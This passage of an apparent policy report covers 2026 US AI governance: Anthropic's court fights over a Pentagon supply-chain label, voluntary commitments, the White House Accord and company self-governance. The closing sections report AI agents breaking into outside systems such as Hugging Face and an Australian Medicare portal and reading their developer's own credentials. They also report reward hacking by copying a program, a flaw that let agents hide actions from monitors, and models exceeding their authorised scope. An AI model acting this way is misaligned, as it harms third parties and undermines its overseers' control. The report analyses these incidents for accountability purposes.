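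Anthropic had unusually direct evidence of motive. Hegseth accused it of "arrogance" in his announcement, and Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown as the company acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government answered that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin did not believe this, partly because Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

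Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process, because it gave the company no chance to respond before imposing the penalties. Officials may skip that step in an emergency, such as when they need to stop a suspected terrorist group from moving its money, but Lin found no such urgency here. If Michael had shown Anthropic his memo, the company could have corrected his mistake about remote access immediately.

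Lin called the measures "illegal and baseless" but rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had violated the separation of powers. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit had been harder to persuade. In April it refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while it considered the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing the military's AI purchases during a war. But the judges also said the case raised "novel and difficult questions", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

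In September, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, decided the main question by interpreting the word "manipulate" in the 2018 act. Anthropic argued that the act was about sabotage and similar hostile conduct. Katsas held that a company manipulates a model when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, whatever its reasons. According to RedState, he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but wrote that manipulation was a "certainty", not just a risk.

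Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its conclusion. The evidence included refusals by Claude. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) mentions government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. Such refusals are a real problem for analysts, but Anthropic developed Claude Gov to handle more of this work, so refusals by other versions would be weak evidence about the model the Pentagon was using in 2026.

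The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. In its view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company refused the contract terms, not because it had spoken publicly about AI safety.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched "manipulate" beyond what Congress intended. The Clearinghouse's summary reports her as saying that Anthropic did meet the definition, apparently because the word "not" is missing. Henderson, Katsas and Rao are all Republican appointees, so the panel did not split along party lines.

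There is a good argument for the narrower reading, because "otherwise manipulate" ends a list of hostile acts, and courts often interpret a general term in such a list by the specific ones before it. If any deliberate change to a product counts, Congress hardly needed to mention sabotage or malice. The majority replied that "manipulate" does not always imply bad intent. It could also point out that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, after writing "an adversary" in the earlier law. The question is close, but the majority's reading has much broader consequences.

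Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, such as help with making chemical weapons, so under the majority's reading, all of them seem to manipulate their products. The Pentagon would still have to find that excluding a company was necessary and that no milder measure would be enough, but it would not have to suspect the company of anything. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the definition of a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

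### Whether both rulings can stand

The two results are compatible readings of different statutes. A supplier that openly limits its product may not be an "adversary" under section 3252, but it can still be a "person" who manipulates the product under section 4713. The D.C. Circuit gave essentially this explanation.

The courts also reviewed different actions and evidence. Lin considered the president's order and the boycott along with the designation, and on the constitutional claims she could use sworn evidence from outside the Pentagon's file. The D.C. Circuit considered the exclusion under section 4713 and asked mainly whether the Pentagon's record supported a judgment Congress had left to the secretary.

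The findings about retaliation are harder to reconcile, because both courts were asking why the same officials had acted against the same company in the same week. They differ partly because an order to boycott a company, accompanied by insults, looks like punishment, while a ban on using its product in the Pentagon's own work looks more like a purchasing decision. But Lin also found retaliation in the section 3252 designation, which Hegseth made on the same day as the one the D.C. Circuit upheld, so the two courts seem to have disagreed about his motives.

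For now, Anthropic's products remain barred from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work for it, while Lin's order protects the company's other business. There was already confusion in the spring because one designation was blocked and another was in force. The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* reported that after Lin's first ruling, the Pentagon's technology chief said the ban still stood. But National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* cited reports that the administration was letting government employees and contractors keep using Claude.

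On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic warned that American companies could face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The case was still open in mid-November. Appeals courts grant few rehearing requests like this, though a dissent and a new legal question probably improve Anthropic's chances.

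### Choosing a supplier or punishing a critic

The argument for deferring to the government is strongest when the government is buying something. Commanders have to know that software will perform a lawful task when they need it, and judges are poorly placed to second-guess commanders. Voters can also remove a president who misuses AI, but they have no say over Anthropic's terms of service.

Anthropic's lawyer accepted at the hearing in May that the Pentagon can refuse to buy Claude, but argued that the government had no need to add a damaging label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The government's best answer is that even if it stops buying Claude, it can still receive it in its contractors' products. That concern is sensible, but Lin found that Michael never mentioned it in his memo and that ordinary purchasing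 rules already provide ways to deal with risky subcontractors.

The government also acted in ways that are hard to reconcile with its stated fear. Lin thought Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act contradicted the designation, because it treated Anthropic as essential to national security. Lin was only partly right, since a product can be essential and still come with unacceptable terms. But a government that seriously suspected a company of sabotage would not force it to supply software to the military. Lin also cited reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in April.

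If courts defer too much, officials can describe almost any critic as untrustworthy and then call the lack of trust a security risk. At a hearing in July, the government's lawyer would not say whether it would be unconstitutional to cancel a contract solely to stop someone criticising the president. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people who work in AI warned that the measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers. The conservative magazine National Review also objected, calling the label "plain old bullying".

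Lin had the stronger evidence about motive because the officials had written their complaints down. The legal protection is weaker when a government punishes a critic without mentioning the criticism, because the motive is then much harder to prove.

### What the cases mean for a ban on a model

Neither court decided whether the government can take a model off the market. The D.C. Circuit's ruling would be of limited help to the government in such a case, because section 4713 covers only what agencies and their contractors use. Commerce could not rely on that section to stop sales to the public.

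The government also has less freedom as a regulator than as a customer. When it acts as an employer or a buyer, courts weigh its practical needs against the right to speak. Lin held that the boycott went beyond buying, so the government had to meet the stricter test that ordinarily applies, although she thought it would have lost under either. A ban on deployment would be regulation, so the government could not defend it by saying that it was free to choose its suppliers.

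It might, however, have better evidence. Lin objected that the Pentagon's record did not support the danger it claimed. Her ruling would not stop a court from giving great weight to tests showing that a model could help someone attack a power grid. The First Amendment protects a company's criticism of the government, but not its sale of a dangerous product.

The right to be heard in advance would probably cause more argument. The government could say that it must act immediately on a flaw in a model already on public sale, such as the one behind the June export order. That claim to urgency is stronger than the Pentagon's in March, when it gave itself six months to remove a product it considered dangerous. Yet Hegseth had formally declared an "urgent national security interest" under section 4713, and the D.C. Circuit upheld his decision, so judges may not demand much proof of urgency in a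 security case.

Even a company with a strong case may get relief too late. Lin issued her temporary order 17 days after Anthropic sued, which is fast for a federal court, but the June restrictions lasted only 18 days. A retaliation claim against those restrictions would also have been harder to prove than the one against Hegseth, because Lutnick's letter gave no reasons.

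## Voluntary commitments made while an order is possible

The June restrictions on Anthropic ended before any judge had ruled on them. A developer that could lose its main product for weeks this way has good reason to agree to officials' requests. Since June 2026 the US government has mostly made requests instead of issuing orders. Companies have given it early access to their models, OpenAI has held back a launch, and six companies have signed a list of safety promises, all of which officials call voluntary.

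### The shadow of hierarchy

Political scientists say that companies in this position regulate themselves in the "shadow of hierarchy", where hierarchy means the state's power to decide without their consent. People negotiate differently if they know that an authority could impose a result, even if it never does. Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, developed the idea in works including *Games Real Actors Play* (1997).

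*New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (2008), by Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert, applies the idea to voluntary agreements in the European plastics and paper industries. A company normally has little reason to pay to keep a promise that its competitors may not make, but if legislation is likely, it may prefer a deal it helped to write. Around 2000, for example, while the European Commission was considering restrictions on PVC, manufacturers promised to phase out lead additives and recycle more of the plastic.

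The theory predicts that companies will keep their promises while they face a credible threat, meaning that the government has the power to act and seems willing to use it. The threat must also depend on whether the company cooperates. In an invented example, cooperating with officials costs a developer $20 million in delayed sales, and an order against its product would cost it $200 million. If the government issues such orders against 30 per cent of companies that refuse to cooperate and 5 per cent of those that agree, refusing adds 25 percentage points of risk, or $50 million in expected losses, so the developer should cooperate. If the government instead issues them against 25 per cent of the companies that agree, refusing adds only $10 million in expected losses, which is less than cooperating would cost, so the developer has no financial reason to cooperate.

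Other developers could have drawn two different lessons from the June order. Anthropic had let government testers attack Fable 5 before launch and still had to withdraw it three days after its release, which suggests that cooperation gives a developer little protection. But the order came only after Anthropic had declined officials' request to withdraw the model, so another company might conclude that it should agree to such requests.

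### What the executive order asked for

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The order was milder than an earlier version. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the time for voluntary review fell from 90 days to 30, which Politico called a victory for the industry. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, according to Newsday. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, also welcomed it but complained that the administration was redoing something it had "hastily dismantled in its first year".

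The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to design the voluntary framework with other officials. The NSA's tests for covered models measure only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a biological weapon would apparently not be covered.

Developers can also help officials choose the "trusted partners" who get a model after the government's review. Early access is meant to let partners such as banks and utilities repair their systems before attackers have the same tool. The public may therefore wait longer than the review's 30 days.

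The government also promises to protect the developer's secrets and guard against leaks by its own staff. But the order, as published in the Federal Register, gives nobody a right they can enforce against the United States. If an official leaked details of a model or the review took 60 days, the developer could sue only under some other law.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

The first test of voluntary commitments came before the framework was ready. On 24 June, with Fable 5 still offline, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would first release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. According to The Information, he said this was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible.

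The request came from two White House offices, one led by the national cyber director and the other responsible for science and technology policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. In its 26 June statement, reproduced in MLex's *OpenAI announces 'limited preview' of GPT-5.6 at White House's request* (2026), OpenAI says it had told the government who the partners were. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI called its situation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's.

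The public release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quotes a White House official who denied that the administration had approved the release. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, citing the June order as barring mandatory licensing. But the order left other laws available to the government, as Anthropic's case had shown.

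OpenAI behaved as the shadow of hierarchy predicts. When Anthropic turned down a voluntary request on 12 June, no government had ever used export controls to withdraw a hosted model. Twelve days later, everyone knew a government could do this, and OpenAI agreed to a less burdensome request. Altman's explanation to his staff also fits the prediction, because he presented complying as the faster way to get to market.

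Still, this is one case, and there are other explanations. Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to selected partners in April without an order, so a staged launch was already a normal precaution for a model with strong cyber skills. Pausing a launch is also easier than withdrawing a product that customers are using. OpenAI might have done much the same without the threat, although it attributed the limit to the government's request.

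Google cooperated too, and said in July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

### A framework that companies had to remember

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Companies had seen a draft and sent back changes, but at the meeting they could not scan or photograph the document. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) says participants were essentially relying on memory.

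Outsiders therefore rely mostly on accounts from people who were briefed. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. One source summed up the definition as "you know what I mean". Companies should submit models that are nearly ready for release. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed records of who uses it, and the developer's employees have limited access. Officials from several parts of the government conduct the review, so no single agency is responsible for the result.

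The limit on employees could matter more than it first appears, because laboratories use unreleased models for their own work, where most proposed rules do not reach them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, notes that an unreleased model was involved in OpenAI's summer hacking incident. But the limit lasts only as long as the review, and a company asked to submit a nearly finished model may have been using it internally for months.

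The framework excludes open-weight models and says that nothing in it should restrict them after release. That is realistic for weights already published, but the government could still test a model before then, when testing would be most useful. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP: Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials told companies in August they were considering this.

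Chinese laboratories are outside the arrangement for a different reason. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source who said American companies cooperate to stay in the government's "good graces", which China does not care about. The theory would predict this, since American officials have little power over models hosted in China.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September the companies made a broader set of promises in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses the president's preferred term for AI. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The text takes up one page, with a second for signatures.

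The Accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
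2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the teams and auditors and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

This resembles how a large bank checks itself. The people who make loans follow rules, a separate risk department watches them, and auditors examine both and report to the directors. A government examiner can also demand to see a bank's books and order changes, but the Accord has no equivalent.

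According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), most of the signatories had already done some of what they promised, and AI executives had been calling for similar measures for weeks. A company that promises to do what it was already doing has to change very little, so keeping the promise would be weak evidence that the government's threats work. Outside audits and board oversight are probably the more demanding commitments.

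It is also unclear which threat the companies were responding to. The June letter had shown that officials could stop a hosted model with a suspected security flaw, but an export control would be a very odd response to a board committee's failure to meet. Legislation is the more relevant threat, and the law firm says that the Accord came amid growing calls for it. But the Accord says only that it may make sense to turn its measures into law over time, and President Trump told reporters that companies should police themselves. Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States will stick to self-regulation. If Héritier and Eckert are right, companies have less reason to keep a burdensome promise when the government has just said that it does not want a law.

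### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the group has no statutory authority. But its leaders have some power through their own jobs. Ferguson's agency is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, and Michael wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic. Companies will probably keep this in mind when the group makes a friendly request.

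The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to recommend how the government should handle AI. If the count began that day, the deadline would be 12 February 2027. The task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on cyberattacks, biological risks and "model control and accountability". Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. But the task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". Michael is to build a system for laboratories to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

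This might fill only part of a gap in the August framework, which had no process for reporting incidents publicly. The public and other companies would not learn what happened from a report to the Pentagon.

In the first case, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Clayton said that the government immediately told Anthropic to help those affected repair their systems and to keep it from happening again. He used the case to explain why the task force was considering mandatory reports, and said that the public wanted the government to be the "cop on the beat" (MeriTalk).

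The task force cannot arrest people as a police officer can. It would probably need Congress to make reporting compulsory through a law that defines an incident, sets a deadline and provides a penalty. Until then, a company that reports late risks the task force's displeasure, which may be enough to make companies that depend on federal goodwill report on time.

Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the best-known American example, FINRA. Stockbrokers have to belong to this private body, which writes rules and can expel members, but the SEC approves the rules and hears appeals. An AI body would be a form of co-regulation if Congress gave it a similar structure. Without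 a statute, a developer that disliked a ruling could leave the organisation.

### The deadlines set in December

The task force met the six signatories on 3 December, and the White House announced dates for several of the promises in a statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how they will put internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls. They also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review whether they are complying.

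The companies agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and stressed the need for standards on how to audit the controls, as the Brazilian site TNOnline's *EUA: gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança com Casa Branca* reports. The companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor that starts in early January will have to use the developer's own rules or write its own. The controls are supposed to cover "critical areas", a term the signatories had still not fully defined, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), which draws on a Semafor report.

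The companies will probably meet the first deadline, since hiring an auditor is easy and not hiring one would be embarrassing. A better test will come if an auditor finds a serious weakness just before a profitable launch.

### Why officials and companies might prefer this

Voluntary arrangements are fast. OpenAI changed its launch plans within days of a request, while Congress had still not passed a general law on frontier models. Voluntary arrangements also let the government ask for something milder than June's worldwide shutdown. With GPT-5.6, officials got a delay of about two weeks, and nobody lost access to a product they already used.

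Each side also has information the other needs. The NSA knows about attacks and weaknesses it cannot publish, and the developer knows how its model works. Clayton argues that a "candid and comprehensive" conversation keeps the government informed at each step without holding companies back. Engineers may well speak more frankly in a voluntary review than to an inspector who could fine them, but that advantage shrinks if they suspect that admitting a weakness could lead to an export order.

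### What is wrong with it

The most serious weakness is that only a small group can read the standard. An official can change an unpublished rule for a company he dislikes, and the company cannot prove that he did. The public can't tell whether a model passed, failed or was never tested. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The government has a good reason to keep the cyber tests secret, because a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them. That does not explain why it also hides the definition of a covered model and the steps of a review.

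Secrecy also makes it hard to show that companies get equal treatment. Forlini's sources say some smaller companies attended the August meeting, but those not invited had no way to learn the rules. Nolan reports that makers of open-weight models worry customers will choose closed models that seem to have government approval. Others think the exemption helps these makers because they avoid the review. Both effects are possible, and a published framework would let people measure them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute fears a secret "de facto licensing regime." Representative Trahan, who wants more regulation than Thierer, also dislikes the secrecy and argues that oversight belongs in a civilian agency where people can question it.

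The arrangements also depend heavily on the current administration. President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in 2023, and President Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office. Within about four months in 2026, the government considered mandatory vetting, withdrew two models, and then praised self-policing. A company planning a model that takes a year to train cannot know which of these policies it will face at launch.

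The promise to "meet regularly" has its own legal risk. Competitors who agree on how to run their businesses can break antitrust law, and Crowell & Moring reports that private plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. The Accord has no legal force, so it cannot protect agreements about safety the way a statute could.

### What would count as a breach

Some of the promises are specific enough to break, and others are not.

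| Promise | What a breach would look like | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| Early government access to a covered model | None, because the company may decline | Commerce might try another export-control letter |
| An internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December | The company lacks either one after that date | Nobody under the Accord; the FTC or SEC if the company falsely claimed to have them |
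| Internal controls for "critical areas", with minimum standards by 31 January | Missing standards would be obvious, weak ones much less so | The FTC or SEC, if the company misled people; a state attorney general, if the controls were also in a safety framework required by state law |
| A meeting of the board committee by 31 January | Strictly none, because the companies only "aim" to hold it | The company's own directors and shareholders |
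| Controls that stop models from entering other systems | A break-in would suggest a failure, but the company could say that it had reasonable controls | The victim, in a lawsuit; prosecutors, if they could prove a crime |

The FTC is the most plausible enforcer of a company's public promises. It has long treated a company that violates its own privacy policy as deceiving its customers, and it could apply the same reasoning to a company that advertised an outside audit and never had one. It would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them, which might be harder with a claim about a board committee than with one about a product audit. The FTC's chairman also helps lead the task force that negotiated the deadlines, so he would have to decide whether to embarrass companies that his own colleagues had been praising.

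Criminal law is of limited use against a developer whose agent escapes from a test. The June order tells the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI, including agents, to break into computers. But the main federal computer-crime law generally requires intent, and the developer would say it did not intend a break-in. Clayton's view that a company is responsible for what its product does is easier to apply in a civil lawsuit, where the victim might only have to prove carelessness.

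All of these options depend on somebody learning about the breach. An auditor who found that a company's controls did not work would report to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires the committee to tell the government or the public.

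## What company self-governance did and failed to do

Few laws governed what happened inside AI laboratories in 2026, so what developers did there depended mostly on rules they had written themselves. Such rules constrain a company only if they make it accept a burden it would otherwise avoid, and outsiders can rely on them only if they can verify that it did so. Keeping a finished product off the market for months easily meets both conditions, because the developer loses sales and anyone can check whether the product is available. Tightening security after the company's own passwords leak hardly meets the first, since any business would do the same.

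A company that governs itself has to set limits, keep them when competitors do not, notice when something goes wrong, and tell the people affected. In 2026 the leading companies were fairly good at setting limits but much worse at noticing and reporting their own failures.

### Setting limits

Several frontier developers publish a safety policy that names dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each, and lists the safeguards the company needs once a model crosses it. OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches "Critical", the highest level for hacking, if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

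This threshold affected what OpenAI did. On 7 August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, was at the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's development, as the framework required, and paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios wrote that this might be the first time a frontier laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. It began releasing the model two days later, but limited the most advanced hacking capabilities to a small group of testers.

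OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged whether Astra had crossed it, and alone decided that the new safeguards were good enough. It published some of its evidence. In a set of tests that tried to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but about one attempt in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, leaving OpenAI's other safeguards to stop it. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that is safe enough for a model this capable.

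Anthropic's decision about Mythos Preview in April is a clearer example of restraint. According to Gizmodo, the company said it would not release the model publicly because of cybersecurity concerns. No law required this, and nobody had reported any harm from the model. Anthropic probably gave up considerable revenue, and anyone could see that the model was not on general sale. The decision passes both parts of the test, although the restricted launch brought Anthropic publicity and close dealings with large customers, and a successor with stronger safeguards went on sale to the public two months later.

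### Keeping limits when rivals do not

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "that could result in a world that is less safe", according to Axios.

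The argument is reasonable, because if a careful company pauses, a careless one may take the lead. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge, and a promise to pause is only useful if the company keeps it when pausing would hurt its business. By 2026 Anthropic's models were much closer to the point where the pledge might have required a pause.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, found in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had recently weakened or abandoned the "red lines" at which they had said they would stop development. The South Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun reports that FLI feared these changes would push other companies to lower their standards.

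Yet OpenAI did slow down that summer, with no assurance that its closest rival would. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that on 14 August Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Four days later, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This stage of training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

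These measures took up OpenAI's time and computing power. The company estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. In September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It also reportedly shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a more convincing sacrifice than a short delay in training. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI did so because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

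Anthropic had also been slowing some of its work, but it did not say so until 31 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its higher-risk training environments (practice tasks and the software that scores them) for several weeks after the summer's incidents. Anthropic also stopped outside organisations' cyber tests of its unreleased models. Nolan (2026) notes that Anthropic was the second of the leading laboratories to disclose a training pause.

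This is consistent with what Anthropic had said two weeks earlier, because pausing some environments is different from pausing a model. But a reader of the August headlines would reasonably have concluded that OpenAI was slowing down and Anthropic was not.

The same post describes an earlier and more impressive slowdown. In April, months before anyone knew of the summer's break-ins, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and stopped developing most new product features. The slowdown was expensive and came before any public scandal, so it passes the first part of the test. It fails the second part because outsiders learned of it almost five months later, and only from Anthropic.

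### Noticing failures

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems several times in 2026, mostly during tests of the models' hacking skills. The table is based on the companies' accounts, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Incident | Who found it | When others learned of it |
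|---|---|---|
| January: an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | Anthropic, in August, while collecting records for an independent reviewer | September |
| From April: Claude models break into the systems of three organisations | Anthropic, in July, after an OpenAI disclosure prompted it to look | 30 July |
| 19 June: an OpenAI agent gets into an Australian government Medicare portal | OpenAI, by 12 August | The Australian government on 10 September; the public on 24 September |
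| 11–13 July: OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data | Hugging Face, which did not know whose model was responsible | Hugging Face reported the attack on 16 July; OpenAI named its models on 21 July |
| Summer: Claude Mythos 5 takes unauthorised actions online during a British government test | The UK's AI Security Institute | 4 August |

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the company's technical report. In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Two weeks later the agents were running their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, and they downloaded four private code repositories.

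OpenAI was also slow to notice what was happening in its own systems. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face reported the intrusion, agents were breaking into part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. They read 956 stored secrets belonging to the company, including credentials for its security monitoring. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have acted sooner on some of the early signs.

Training had made matters worse. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI found it had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their surroundings when their proper tools failed. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program copied the original instead and received full credit.

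By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms. At both companies, people overruled software that had flagged a problem. Better monitoring software would not be enough to solve this, because someone also needs the time to investigate a warning and the authority to stop work that colleagues are waiting for.

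In its first search for incidents, in July, Anthropic checked about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three break-ins. It found a fourth only when gathering records for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. Some of the test runs involved had lasted more than a day, but Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after such tests ended.

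Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the break-ins closer to operational failures, saying the models had believed they were in a simulation. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that the models had acted recklessly, interpreting the evidence in whatever way let them continue. Mythos 5, for example, published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe, and one of its new monitoring methods would still have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

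To its credit, Anthropic published these unflattering findings, along with the full Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis. But the correction shows why a company's first account of its own failure deserves some suspicion, even if the company is honest. Anthropic says it had limited time for the first analysis because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems that OpenAI had missed. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

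### Telling the people affected

The Australian case is the clearest failure of disclosure. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. On 19 June the agent got into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs, but the company did not tell Australia until 10 September. The delay of at least 29 days was almost twice the 15 days that California's SB 53 allows for reporting critical safety incidents, although this incident may not have been serious enough to qualify.

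OpenAI sent its warning to an email address that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, provides for security tips from the public. The agency's staff did not see it until the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident only nine days after the email. The government was therefore partly responsible for the delay, and it was also at fault for failing to detect the intrusion in June. But OpenAI had broken into a government's computers, and it could be expected to telephone a senior official.

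OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still called the situation "obviously unacceptable" and complained about the late notice, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The incident has strengthened his government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027.

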